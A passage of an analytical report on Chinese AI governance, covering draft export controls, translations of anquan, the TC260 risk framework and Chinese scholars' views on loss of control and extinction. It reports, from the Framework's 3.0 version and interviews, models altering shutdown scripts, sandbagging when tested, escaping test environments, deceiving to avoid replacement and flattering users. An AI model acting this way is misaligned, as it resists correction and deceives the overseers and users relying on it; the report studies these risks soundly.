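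The Trump administration instead offers American systems to partners who buy them. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026) contrasts Chinese promises of wider participation with the Genesis Mission, an American programme that joins the data of national laboratories to private computing power and is open mainly to trusted researchers. Khodachek and Leksyutina work in Russia and wrote for China Daily. Comparing Chinese diplomatic texts with an American research programme favours China, since Beijing does not open its defence laboratories' data to the world either.

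### Open models with dangerous abilities

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trained a model that could find unknown flaws in hospital software and write the code to exploit them. If the company published the weights, users in any country could run and adapt the model, but attackers could train away its safeguards and nobody could recall it. If the company offered the model only through its own servers, it could refuse requests and close accounts, but foreign users would depend on a Chinese firm, which falls short of the national control over technology that Chinese authors defend. Keeping the model private would deny access altogether.

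Publishing this particular model would do the most harm in the countries that open access is supposed to help, because they have few security engineers and are the slowest to repair their software. Concern for development is therefore a reason to oppose its release. Defenders of release can reply that hospitals would get the tool as well as attackers, and that withholding it gains little time because open models are only about half a year behind closed ones in hacking. But software teams can repair a great deal in half a year.

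In their draft, Gu and colleagues recommend open-source communities and warn of terrorists misusing AI, but they do not say what should happen when the misused model is open. Su and Jia defend openness but do not say at what point it should end.

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 on limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. Trivium China, a consultancy, saw Beijing as weighing competitiveness against security risk, while Washington moved to restrict Chinese models.

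The commerce and science ministries published a milder draft on 16 October 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained in answers to reporters how the draft would treat a Chinese company that supplied a restricted model abroad:

| How the company supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, online software or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
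| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| By publishing it as open source | Automatic licence, issued almost on filing |
| By installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| By installing it locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary export licence |

Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is also exempt. This is a strange way to control exports, because a company that installs a restricted model for one foreign bank needs a full licence, while a company that gives the same model to everyone gets an automatic one. The one safeguard is a ban on exporting technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The ministry has not said whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happens to write malware well. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is only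 restricted, not banned.

### China's draft export controls

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure. The restricted items include designs for stacked AI chips and voiceprint recognition. The catalogue is still a draft, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in advance since 16 October.

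Chinese officials have harshly criticised American export controls. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), when Washington issued its chip-diffusion rule in January 2025, the commerce ministry predicted severe damage to companies worldwide, while the foreign ministry spoke of "building walls, decoupling and discrimination" and wanted all countries to have access to AI's benefits. In July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions over the alleged copying of American models, the commerce ministry again accused Washington of politicising technology.

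The ministry says its own controls are different because the listed tools could be used against infrastructure and government systems, and because controls help keep AI under human control. It adds that the draft targets no country, that every major economy has controls, and that most Chinese AI technology will stay freely exportable. Companies would also get easier terms for joint research abroad, running their own data centres overseas and taking part in international standards.

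These reasons hold for part of the list. Few people in any country would gain from the free export of malware generators, and a government can reasonably block the export of models trained on its secrets. The draft also names no enemy, whereas the American rule sorted countries into groups. But neither government's controls cover openly published models, so Beijing's exemption for open source is less distinctive than it sounds.

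The safety argument does not explain the stacked chips or the voiceprint software. The commercial reasons that Chinese commentators give are more plausible. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps prevent cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by countries that restrict China's own research. Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) speak openly of protecting core technologies. Earlier in the year, regulators consulted leading companies on how to stop Western buyers acquiring Chinese technology and top start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The registration rule fits that aim because it also covers technology whose owner becomes a foreign entity. AsiaOne's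 *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the competition with Washington.

A government is entitled to protect its industry, as Beijing and Washington both do, but Chinese officials can't consistently describe American protection as an attack on other countries' development and their own as routine management. If rules that slow the spread of a technology need a justification that countries without it could accept, neither government can justify them by saying it would lose its lead.

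The solar items show this more plainly, because cheap solar power is a clear case of development. The ministry says the controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies, so a poor country could keep buying Chinese panels but could not freely obtain the newest methods of making them. With the large exception of open models, the AI rules divide access in a similar way. They allow use through an interface but require a licence to transfer the restricted technology.

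The ministry also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing and joint rule-making. This preference is mild because any state may join WAICO, but countries outside the Shanghai-based organisation could wait longer for the same technology.

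## Does the Chinese word for safety mean the same thing?

Chinese officials invoke anquan (安全) both to defend export controls on AI and to call for cooperation against loss of control. In English, "safety" usually means freedom from accidents and "security" means protection from adversaries, so a translator has to choose between them even when the Chinese author meant both.

Other languages have equally broad words, such as German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. Chinese authors can narrow the meaning by adding a second word, as in 国家安全 (national security) or 食品安全 (food safety). But adding "AI" hardly narrows the meaning, because an AI system can crash a car, help an enemy or spread a banned opinion.

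### One word, two translations

The same two characters appear in all four of these phrases:

| Chinese phrase | Usual English version | What anquan refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 全球安全倡议 | Global Security Initiative | Relations between states |
| 全球AI安全峰会 | AI Safety Summit (Bletchley, 2023) | Severe harm from frontier models |
| 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Almost every harm connected with AI |
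| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | Keeping AI under human control |

The first three occur in an article by Liu and Xu (2025), *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's Approach and Strategic Practices in Advancing Global AI Security Governance"). Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, of a Marxism school in Chengdu, translate 安全治理 as "security governance". Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026) do the same in the English title of an engineering article on the risks of language models. The committee that writes the AI Safety Governance Framework translates the same term as "safety governance", although the anquan in the committee's name is translated as part of "cybersecurity".

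Journalists also switch between "safety" and "security" when translating anquan. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) uses "safety" for the Framework but links to an earlier story with "security governance framework" in its headline. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) explains the principles of "AI security" in a document with "AI Safety" in its title, and omits anquan when it translates the two main classes of risk.

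These choices can make governments appear to agree when they do not. A British official who sees the title "AI Safety Governance Framework" will probably expect the document to cover the subjects of the Bletchley summit. It covers some of them, but also "ideological security" and foreign export controls. Two governments could sign a statement on AI safety while one was thinking mainly of engineered viruses and the other mainly of political rumours.

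Translation can also hide agreement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the official English of Xi's July speech, in which monitoring and early-warning systems would "strengthen the line of security". To an English reader, that sounds like defence against an enemy. The Framework's latest version has almost the same sentence in Chinese, but the term it uses, 安全底线, means a minimum that nobody may fall below.

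Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, uses the phrase in the title of an article about preventing an AI "Chernobyl". Weng recommends thresholds, planning for the worst case, and spare capacity to absorb errors, all of which an English-speaking engineer would call safety. But the grant that funded the article was for research on national security law.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but both names become 人工智能安全研究所 in Chinese if the translator uses anquan (安全) for both "safety" and "security". To show the change, the translator needs a different word, such as anbao (安保, protection).

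### How the Framework sorts risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official list of what anquan covers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes it. The committee has issued a version each September since 2024, and released the third on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"). None of the three is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the latest as a benchmark.

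In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the committee separated inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, from risks in its application. Each class has 13 entries. Sorted by meaning instead, they show how much the word takes in:

| Sense of anquan | Examples from version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Content and political stability | False information that threatens national and "ideological" security |
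| Data | Leaks of personal information; poisoned training data |
| Threats from other states | "Cognitive warfare"; export restrictions that cut off chips |
| Accidents | Wrong decisions by self-driving cars or diagnostic systems |
| Frontier risk | Help for non-experts in making biological or nuclear weapons; AI that tries to take control from people |

The translators sometimes printed "safety and security" together, which is clumsy but accurate.

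Loss of control came last of the 26 risks, listed under "ethical risks" after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. The committee described AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, which is close to the most serious Western warnings. But it offered little to prevent this. Its two technical measures against ethical risks were to filter out discrimination and to give systems in key sectors emergency controls. It also recommended that developers register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, but did not specify the threshold.

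In Version 2.0, published in September 2025, the committee added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects such as job losses, and made preventing loss of control a separate governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that human control also comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, and that the committee suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee also warned that terrorists might learn about weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents.

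TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still includes loss of control in its fifth principle, and its introduction to the risk classes gives escape from human control as an example of a derivative risk. The most revealing change is that the committee now lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) under inherent risks, in the same group as false output. It cites industry reports of models that altered their shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee filed such conduct under ethics in 2024, as a possibility for the future, but now treats it as a technical fault that has already occurred.

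The word's other senses remain. The committee still counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk, alongside flaws in chips and software. It also warns that false or biased training data can harm the "alignment" (对齐) of a model's values and lead to illegal output. Western researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. In China, illegal output includes banned political speech, so a model that Chinese regulators consider well aligned would also have to avoid such speech.

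The committee names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative platform for cooperation on AI safety governance, but official accounts of the organisation describe this role only vaguely.

The committee's actions are better evidence of its priorities than the order of a list. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the Framework, it published guidelines for emergencies involving AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that they cover three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, data breaches and cyberattacks. The highest of their four levels of severity includes, for example, large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines do not mention loss of control. Sheehan and Singer likewise find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI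 rules. In the Framework, officials have added frontier risk to the meaning of anquan, but content and data still came first in the detailed rules when the guidelines came out.

### AI in the Global Security Initiative

Liu and Xu define AI security using the concept behind Xi's 2022 Global Security Initiative, which calls for security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. They pose a question about each of these four qualities. TC260 commits to the same four in the Framework's opening principles.

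- **Common** settles whose security counts. They answer that every state's does, so no country may advance in AI by harming the security or the right to development of others. All take part as equals, but stronger countries carry more responsibility.
- **Comprehensive** settles what needs protecting. First comes digital sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over data and technology within its borders. Then come data, algorithms and computing power, and the last of these includes a supply of advanced chips that foreigners cannot cut off.
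- **Cooperative** describes the method, which is dialogue, with the UN at the centre, and not military pressure or blocs.
- **Sustainable** explains what makes security last. Liu and Xu's answer is development: more innovation, AI in more industries, and technical aid to poorer countries.

Under this definition almost any useful activity contributes to security. Liu and Xu count a Chinese-funded supercomputing centre in Zimbabwe among China's contributions. They also include the Shanghai consensus of July 2025 on keeping control of systems more intelligent than people, although Chinese and Western scientists signed it together. They mention loss of control only there and in a sentence about the Framework, late in the article. Their account of today's insecurity is mainly about American efforts to stay ahead, technology alliances and military AI.

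The scheme has an advantage for countries without frontier companies. A government in Harare may reasonably worry more about a foreign supplier cutting off its cloud services than about a rogue model, and a definition limited to frontier risk would omit that worry. The scheme's weakness is that Liu and Xu do not rank the things they protect. A government that quickly built a large domestic computing cluster, with little testing of the models trained on it, would gain sovereignty and secure its supply of computing, but it would also make accidents and loss of control more likely. All of these concerns fall under anquan, and the four adjectives give the government no way to choose between them.

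Xi has opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials usually use to criticize American trade restrictions. Liu and Xu's concept is at least as broad as the one behind those restrictions, and Su and Jia's complaint about securitization could apply to it too.

### Who gains from a definition of risk?

If a definition of security can serve a government's interests, a definition of AI risk can as well. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong Ting (2025) argues that defining AI risk has become a field of international competition. Dong asks why scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI might threaten human survival, yet their countries go back to competing. Dong thinks the warnings fail because the countries are competing partly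 over the warnings themselves.

The first premise is that people do not agree on what danger AI poses. Experts could measure the blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon, and most climate scientists accept the same indicators. With AI, Dong writes, nobody can convince everyone that the greatest risk is mass unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something nobody has thought of. This is true of the greatest risk, but governments rarely need to rank risks before they act. They make rules to limit aircraft noise and prevent crashes without first agreeing which is worse. Some AI dangers can also be measured, such as by testing whether a model breaks into a computer.

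Dong's second premise is that where evidence does not settle the matter, each party stresses the danger that suits its interests. The United States emphasises existential risk from frontier models, which makes its technology companies both the source of the danger and necessary partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where its experience in regulating data is useful. China calls AI safety a global public good that a few countries should not monopolise. Companies and professions do the same. OpenAI stresses alignment, Anthropic promotes its "constitutional AI", and economists warn about jobs.

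The American example was already out of date when Dong published it in September 2025, because the United States had removed "safety" from its institute's name. Five months later in New Delhi, Kratsios attacked the focus on speculative risks. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose Shanghai speech opens the article, also does not fit the premise well, because he has given the same warning since leaving Google. Interest therefore explains only some of the emphasis.

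Dong infers from these premises that governments and companies have reversed the usual order, first constructing a story about risk and then deducing the technical threats from it. In Dong's view, power lies in getting one's own definition accepted as "scientific consensus". The premises don't support a conclusion this strong. An engineer who sells bridge repairs has a motive to say that a bridge is unsafe, but the bridge may still be unsafe.

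Dong answers much of this objection with a reservation: "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality." Technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. With that reservation, the argument becomes a more modest and well-supported claim about which hazards get attention and money, not whether those hazards exist.

Dong recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different models and learn from one another, and rejects the search for one global framework. This approach suits hazards that stay mostly inside one country, such as unfair hiring software. It suits an engineered virus much less well, since a failed experiment in one country would harm the others before they could learn from it.

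Dong applies the argument to Chinese definitions too, but more gently. Dong explains who profits from the American and European positions, but writes that the Chinese one would "serve humanity's common interests", while also calling it a narrative that challenges Western dominance. The statement that "AI safety is a global public good" is a claim about who should manage risk, not a definition of risk.

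The Framework is a better test, and parts of it fit Dong's argument well. TC260 lists an export ban as an inherent risk, although a ban is another government's decision and not a defect of AI. This turns a trade dispute into a safety problem. "Ideological security" similarly protects the Communist Party as well as the public.

Other parts are more credible because they go against Chinese interests. In version 3.0 the committee writes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open-source models, and that nobody can repair every copy afterwards. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. The committee also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

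Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 addressed mainly Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The committee released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. A government that named loss of control only to gain influence abroad would have little reason to include it in guidance for its own companies. Some evidence suggests the framework was also aimed abroad, since each version has an official English translation and TC260 presents the series as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

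### Qi Haotian's four kinds of relation

Dong explains why states disagree about risk in general. Qi Haotian, whose 2025 article rejects the choice between competition and cooperation, tries to predict where they will cooperate anyway. Qi's model uses two variables, how much harm a use of AI could do and how likely people are to recognise the risk (风险可识别度). Qi leaves probability out of the first because it would overlap with the second. Testers can often find a coding error, a data leak or a hardware fault early, but they have much more trouble with harm that builds up slowly or arises when several systems interact in an unfamiliar setting.

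Qi reasons that states share a threat and have some basis for trust when they can recognise a danger, but suspect one another when they cannot. The amount of possible harm then determines how far they move towards trust or suspicion.

| | High potential harm | Low potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to recognise** | Regulation and containment: AI in nuclear command | Joint development: Chinese–German digital factories |
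| **Hard to recognise** | Race and confrontation: autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: electricity for computing |

Xi and Biden stressed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Qi calls this passive cooperation. The two sides don't want to develop anything together, but both want to avoid a fatal mistake, so hotlines and incident notices are possible even between rivals with little trust.

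Cooperation can be more ambitious in the factories because a failure there would do limited damage and engineers would soon notice it. Chinese and German partners share technical standards and methods for predicting machine faults. Qi expects joint research funds, open markets and technical exchange to work in this setting.

Autonomous weapons might set off or escalate a conflict in unforeseen ways, and each side doubts the other's intentions. Qi therefore expects states to build up their own defences, restrict technology and recruit allies. A treaty that depended on trust would be premature.

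In the last case, AI's demand for electricity does not directly threaten national security, so governments see no urgent reason to plan together. They build their own data centres and cooperate little, but they do not become hostile to one another.

Two governments may judge the same harm differently, which complicates matters. Qi's example is personal data, where China and the EU see a serious risk and the United States a smaller one. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and the two sides agreed on a new one only after Washington strengthened its protections. When the risk is also hard to recognise, such differences cause friction. Qi contrasts American concern about keeping autonomous weapons controllable with Russia's insistence that each state decide for itself how to use them.

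The electricity example is the weakest. Data centres have meters, and the International Energy Agency publishes forecasts of their consumption, so the risk is fairly easy to recognise. By Qi's rule, governments should therefore be developing solutions together. They mostly are not, which suggests that commercial rivalry or indifference also matters. Qi chose the cases because they were typical of each type, so they illustrate the model but do not test it.

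In the article, "recognising a risk" can also mean either knowing what could go wrong or knowing what a rival is doing. The nuclear case is easy to recognise only in the first sense. Everyone can picture a machine launching a missile by mistake, but Beijing cannot see the software in American command centres. That may be why the two presidents could agree on a principle with no way to check it.

Qi expects relations between states to change as the technology does. If better tests make a dangerous use of AI easier to recognise, states may move from racing to containment, but a sudden new capability can push them back to racing. By Qi's criteria, loss of control would at first belong with the risks that lead to racing, since the harm could be enormous and hard to foresee. The incidents that TC260 now lists make loss of control somewhat easier to recognise, and shared testing methods could help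 further. With those methods, each government would know what to look for in its own laboratories, but not what was happening in the other's.

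## How seriously does the literature take loss of control and extinction?

Governments can share tests for loss of control only if they mean the same thing by it. At the end of 2025 Chinese authors had no established definition, according to the entry on the term by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law. The entry appears in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The glossary grew out of a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where CISS and the Brookings Institution exchanged 20 terms and wrote their own definitions of nine, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

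### What counts as loss of control

Li starts from the ordinary meaning of the Chinese word for control (控制), which is keeping something within limits. This requires people to be able to assess it accurately and correct its course. Li considers an AI system out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Li also counts extremists' use of a model to learn how to make weapons as a loss of control over dangerous knowledge.

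The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the expert assessment that governments agreed to commission at Bletchley, has a much narrower definition. Its writers use the term for general-purpose systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The two definitions give different answers in simple cases:

| Case | Li's definition | *International AI Safety Report* |
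|---|---|---|
| An office agent deletes files against its owner's orders, and the owner switches it off and restores them | Loss of control | Not loss of control, because recovery is easy |
| A terrorist learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent | Loss of control over knowledge | Not loss of control, because a person is directing the system |
| A system copies itself to servers in many countries and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |

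A Chinese article that warns of 失控 (loss of control) may be about faulty software. Readers can tell whether the author fears a catastrophe only from the events the article describes.

Li suggests borrowing two further tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also helps to plan its operations, and "effective control" if it ordered the particular act. Applied to AI, the tests would distinguish a company that sets an agent's general task from one that approves each step. But the tests are meant for assigning responsibility, and a developer could be responsible for a model it can no longer stop.

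Western sources don't agree on what "loss of control" means either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition on whether they can regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that most writers never define control itself, and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

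### Scientists who name extinction

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been the bluntest. According to MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4.

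Zeng's reasons have changed since then. In May 2023 Zeng told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily that the main reason for the first signature was the speed of commercial release (Shen, 2023). Zeng said generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and few of the companies building them talked about prevention. Zeng thought a six-month pause would help but be too short.

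By January 2026 Zeng was worried about superintelligence itself. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), an interview with a People's Daily commentator, Zeng named failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks, warning that a small mismatch between a system's goals and human values could become catastrophic as the system's abilities grew. Zeng doubted that training on human feedback, the usual way to teach models values, would work on a superintelligence, and hoped that such a system would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This is an aim rather than a method, and it fits awkwardly with the official demand for lasting human control, since a system with its own moral judgment might refuse an order.

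Andrew Yao of Tsinghua spoke of "existential risks" in June 2025 and warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned in July 2025 that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Other senior scientists share part of this concern. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows the views of several over many years. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the 2023 pause letter, but later said that people should strengthen defences rather than slow development. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang meant that nobody could make them reliable, and was most worried at the time about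 deepfake fraud. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wants people to keep control of AI agents, but stresses that large models mostly compute the likeliest output and lack genuine perception, according to China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). This is more a reason to doubt that models have intentions than to doubt that they could cause great harm, since a system can pursue a harmful course without perceiving anything.

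### Extreme risk as one item on a list

Policy scholars usually list extreme risk alongside other AI risks. In a People's Daily interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan of Tsinghua sorts AI risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. Xue calls loss of control the most concerning, and says that it and misuse have begun to appear. Xue most wants to avoid a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become.

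In November 2025, researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because they thought it extremely severe but unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely but not very severe. This method works well for harms that officials can repair afterwards, but preparation for an irreversible harm has to start while it is still unlikely. The researchers partly allow for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

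Security scholars add the danger of war. In a 2025 interview reported by AI Safety in China, Li Yan of CICIR warned that people might lose control of advanced self-learning systems, and that rival powers, uncertain about each other's technology, might misjudge one another and slide into confrontation. The two dangers can make each other worse, since a government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough has a reason to cut its own safety tests short. Li Yan blames Washington for much of this rivalry and describes China's response as self-reliance, openness and supervision of risk, but does not consider how Washington might see Chinese self-reliance.

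### A legal power to stop

Legal scholars have proposed the most concrete measure. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two teams drafting model AI laws for China, cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Zhou wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, and calls this a "safety valve".

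A scholar committed to national sovereignty can support this kind of pause, because each government would stop its own laboratories without foreign inspectors. But it would do little to stop a race, because each government would control only its own laboratories. If Beijing halted a training run in Hangzhou, a laboratory in California could carry on, and Chinese officials would know that when deciding whether to act. Zhou also wants strict conditions on when the power can be used, to prevent abuse, and concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

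In early 2026, Zhou's colleagues at the Academy announced changes to their model law that would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, where the other team works, listed loss of control among the extreme risks that a future law should cover. The two teams increasingly share members, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent groups would.

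### Doubters and philosophers

Some international relations scholars doubt the importance of existential risk, but few say so outright. Dong Ting comes closest, by treating existential risk as a story that suits American companies. Su and Jia worry that AI crowds out other technologies, which is a different complaint from saying that AI's present harms are neglected. Their examples of the dangers of spreading frontier models are fake news and the manipulation of opinion.

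The argument that present harms should come first is easier to find in English than in Chinese. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. This argument is stronger the more the two kinds of work compete, and some work serves both. For example, testers who learn to detect deception in today's models help to prevent fraud as well as a later loss of control.

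In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, takes superintelligence seriously and finds difficulties in several of the remedies scientists have proposed. Using weaker systems to align a stronger one, for example, requires the weak to defeat the strong. Yang instead proposes a principle for the superintelligence itself, which should treat human beings as ends and shut itself down when ordered, without arguing or making copies of itself. But a system that reliably followed this principle would already be under control, and the principle gives no method for building one.

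In November 2025, Yang published *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI") in one of the country's leading social science journals, arguing that superintelligence would be a break with earlier AI, not its next stage. A Fudan report from June 2026, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes the risk as "ontological", meaning that superintelligence would change how human beings exist. It proposes an ethical contract between people and machines. Software would watch for conflicts, suspend them and pass them to people to decide.

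The English translation of this report says the risk has "an existential nature", which readers could easily misunderstand. In English discussion of AI, existential risk usually means extinction or permanent ruin, but the Chinese original uses 生存论, a term from philosophical writing on human existence. In that sense, people who have come to depend on intelligent systems for every decision face an existential problem even if they are in good health.

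### AI as a new species

David Daokui Li, a Tsinghua economist and former adviser to China's central bank, goes further than any of these scholars. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, an English-language essay, he and Shuyu Wu, also of Tsinghua, argue that AI is a new species whose members are forming a society of their own. They think this society endangers humanity more than nuclear weapons or climate change do.

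Li and Wu argue that chatbots are a new species because they flatter users to keep them talking and withhold answers that might cause harm. They infer from this that chatbots have objectives, and they hold that any entity acting on autonomous objectives has subjective awareness. This definition of awareness is too broad, since a chess program also pursues an objective without anyone directing each move. Li and Wu also trace the flattery to the commercial interests of the companies that build the chatbots, so the objective seems to belong to the companies rather than the chatbots.

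The danger they describe does not depend on consciousness, however. They expect people to hand over power grids, military decisions and the supply of information because AI does the work better, until no human alternative remains. People would lose control "not through conquest, but through indispensability". Well-behaved systems might bring this about faster than unreliable ones. This illustrates the claim in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without AI seizing it, and the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition could cover it if withdrawing the systems became too costly.

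Li and Wu recommend regular talks between governments, a "Grand AI Constitution" that would set the character of AI agents and ban the most dangerous kinds, and a convention at which humanity would negotiate with AI as an equal. They present the convention as a Chinese idea, contrasting a Western philosophy of conquest with a Chinese one of coexistence. Few of their colleagues would accept it. Xue Lan also speaks of partnership, but insists that people keep ultimate control. The convention also conflicts with the constitution, because humanity would not be negotiating with an equal if it had already set AI's character.

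### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Yang and colleagues, citing the statement's Chinese web page, report that it had more than 130,000 signatures by February 2026, but that total does not show how many signatories were Chinese. Chinese signatures on the 2023 pause letter are easier to trace because Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun have both discussed signing it.

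Zeng's January interview is the clearest Chinese-language discussion of the October statement. The commentator, Peng Fei, described the statement as an appeal to postpone (暂缓) superintelligence, which is softer than a prohibition. Neither mentioned whether Zeng had signed it. Zeng did not explicitly endorse a ban, but defended the concern behind it, called for safety to be the "first principle" of any superintelligence project and said it was better to go a little more slowly than to rush. Zeng also wanted an international institution that could carry out its decisions, which the UN's panel and Dialogue cannot do.

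China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published the interview in English in February, with "prohibition" in quotation marks and a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The English text, which the Macau Post Daily reprinted, keeps the advice to slow down but omits Zeng's remark that loss of control is a core risk and his examples of current models that deceive people to avoid replacement. Foreign readers therefore saw milder warnings than Chinese readers did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were meant mainly to impress foreigners.

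Xue Lan was more cautious about a pause. In the July 2026 interview, Xue noted that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to stop. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the danger of self-improving AI but did not answer the question. Yang and colleagues mention the pause letter and the October statement in a single sentence, as initiatives that draw attention to safety, then turn to the ethics of living with superintelligence. Chinese-language writers have expressed sympathy for the prohibition more often than they have supported it or criticized it in detail.

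### Sabotage as deterrence

The strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) has had even less discussion. They expect a system of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI provokes its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

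1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore acts to sabotage the American project.
3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war.

The argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe, so Chinese reactions matter a great deal. But the media study found only six Chinese items about the proposal, and scholarly replies in Chinese that name it are hard to find.

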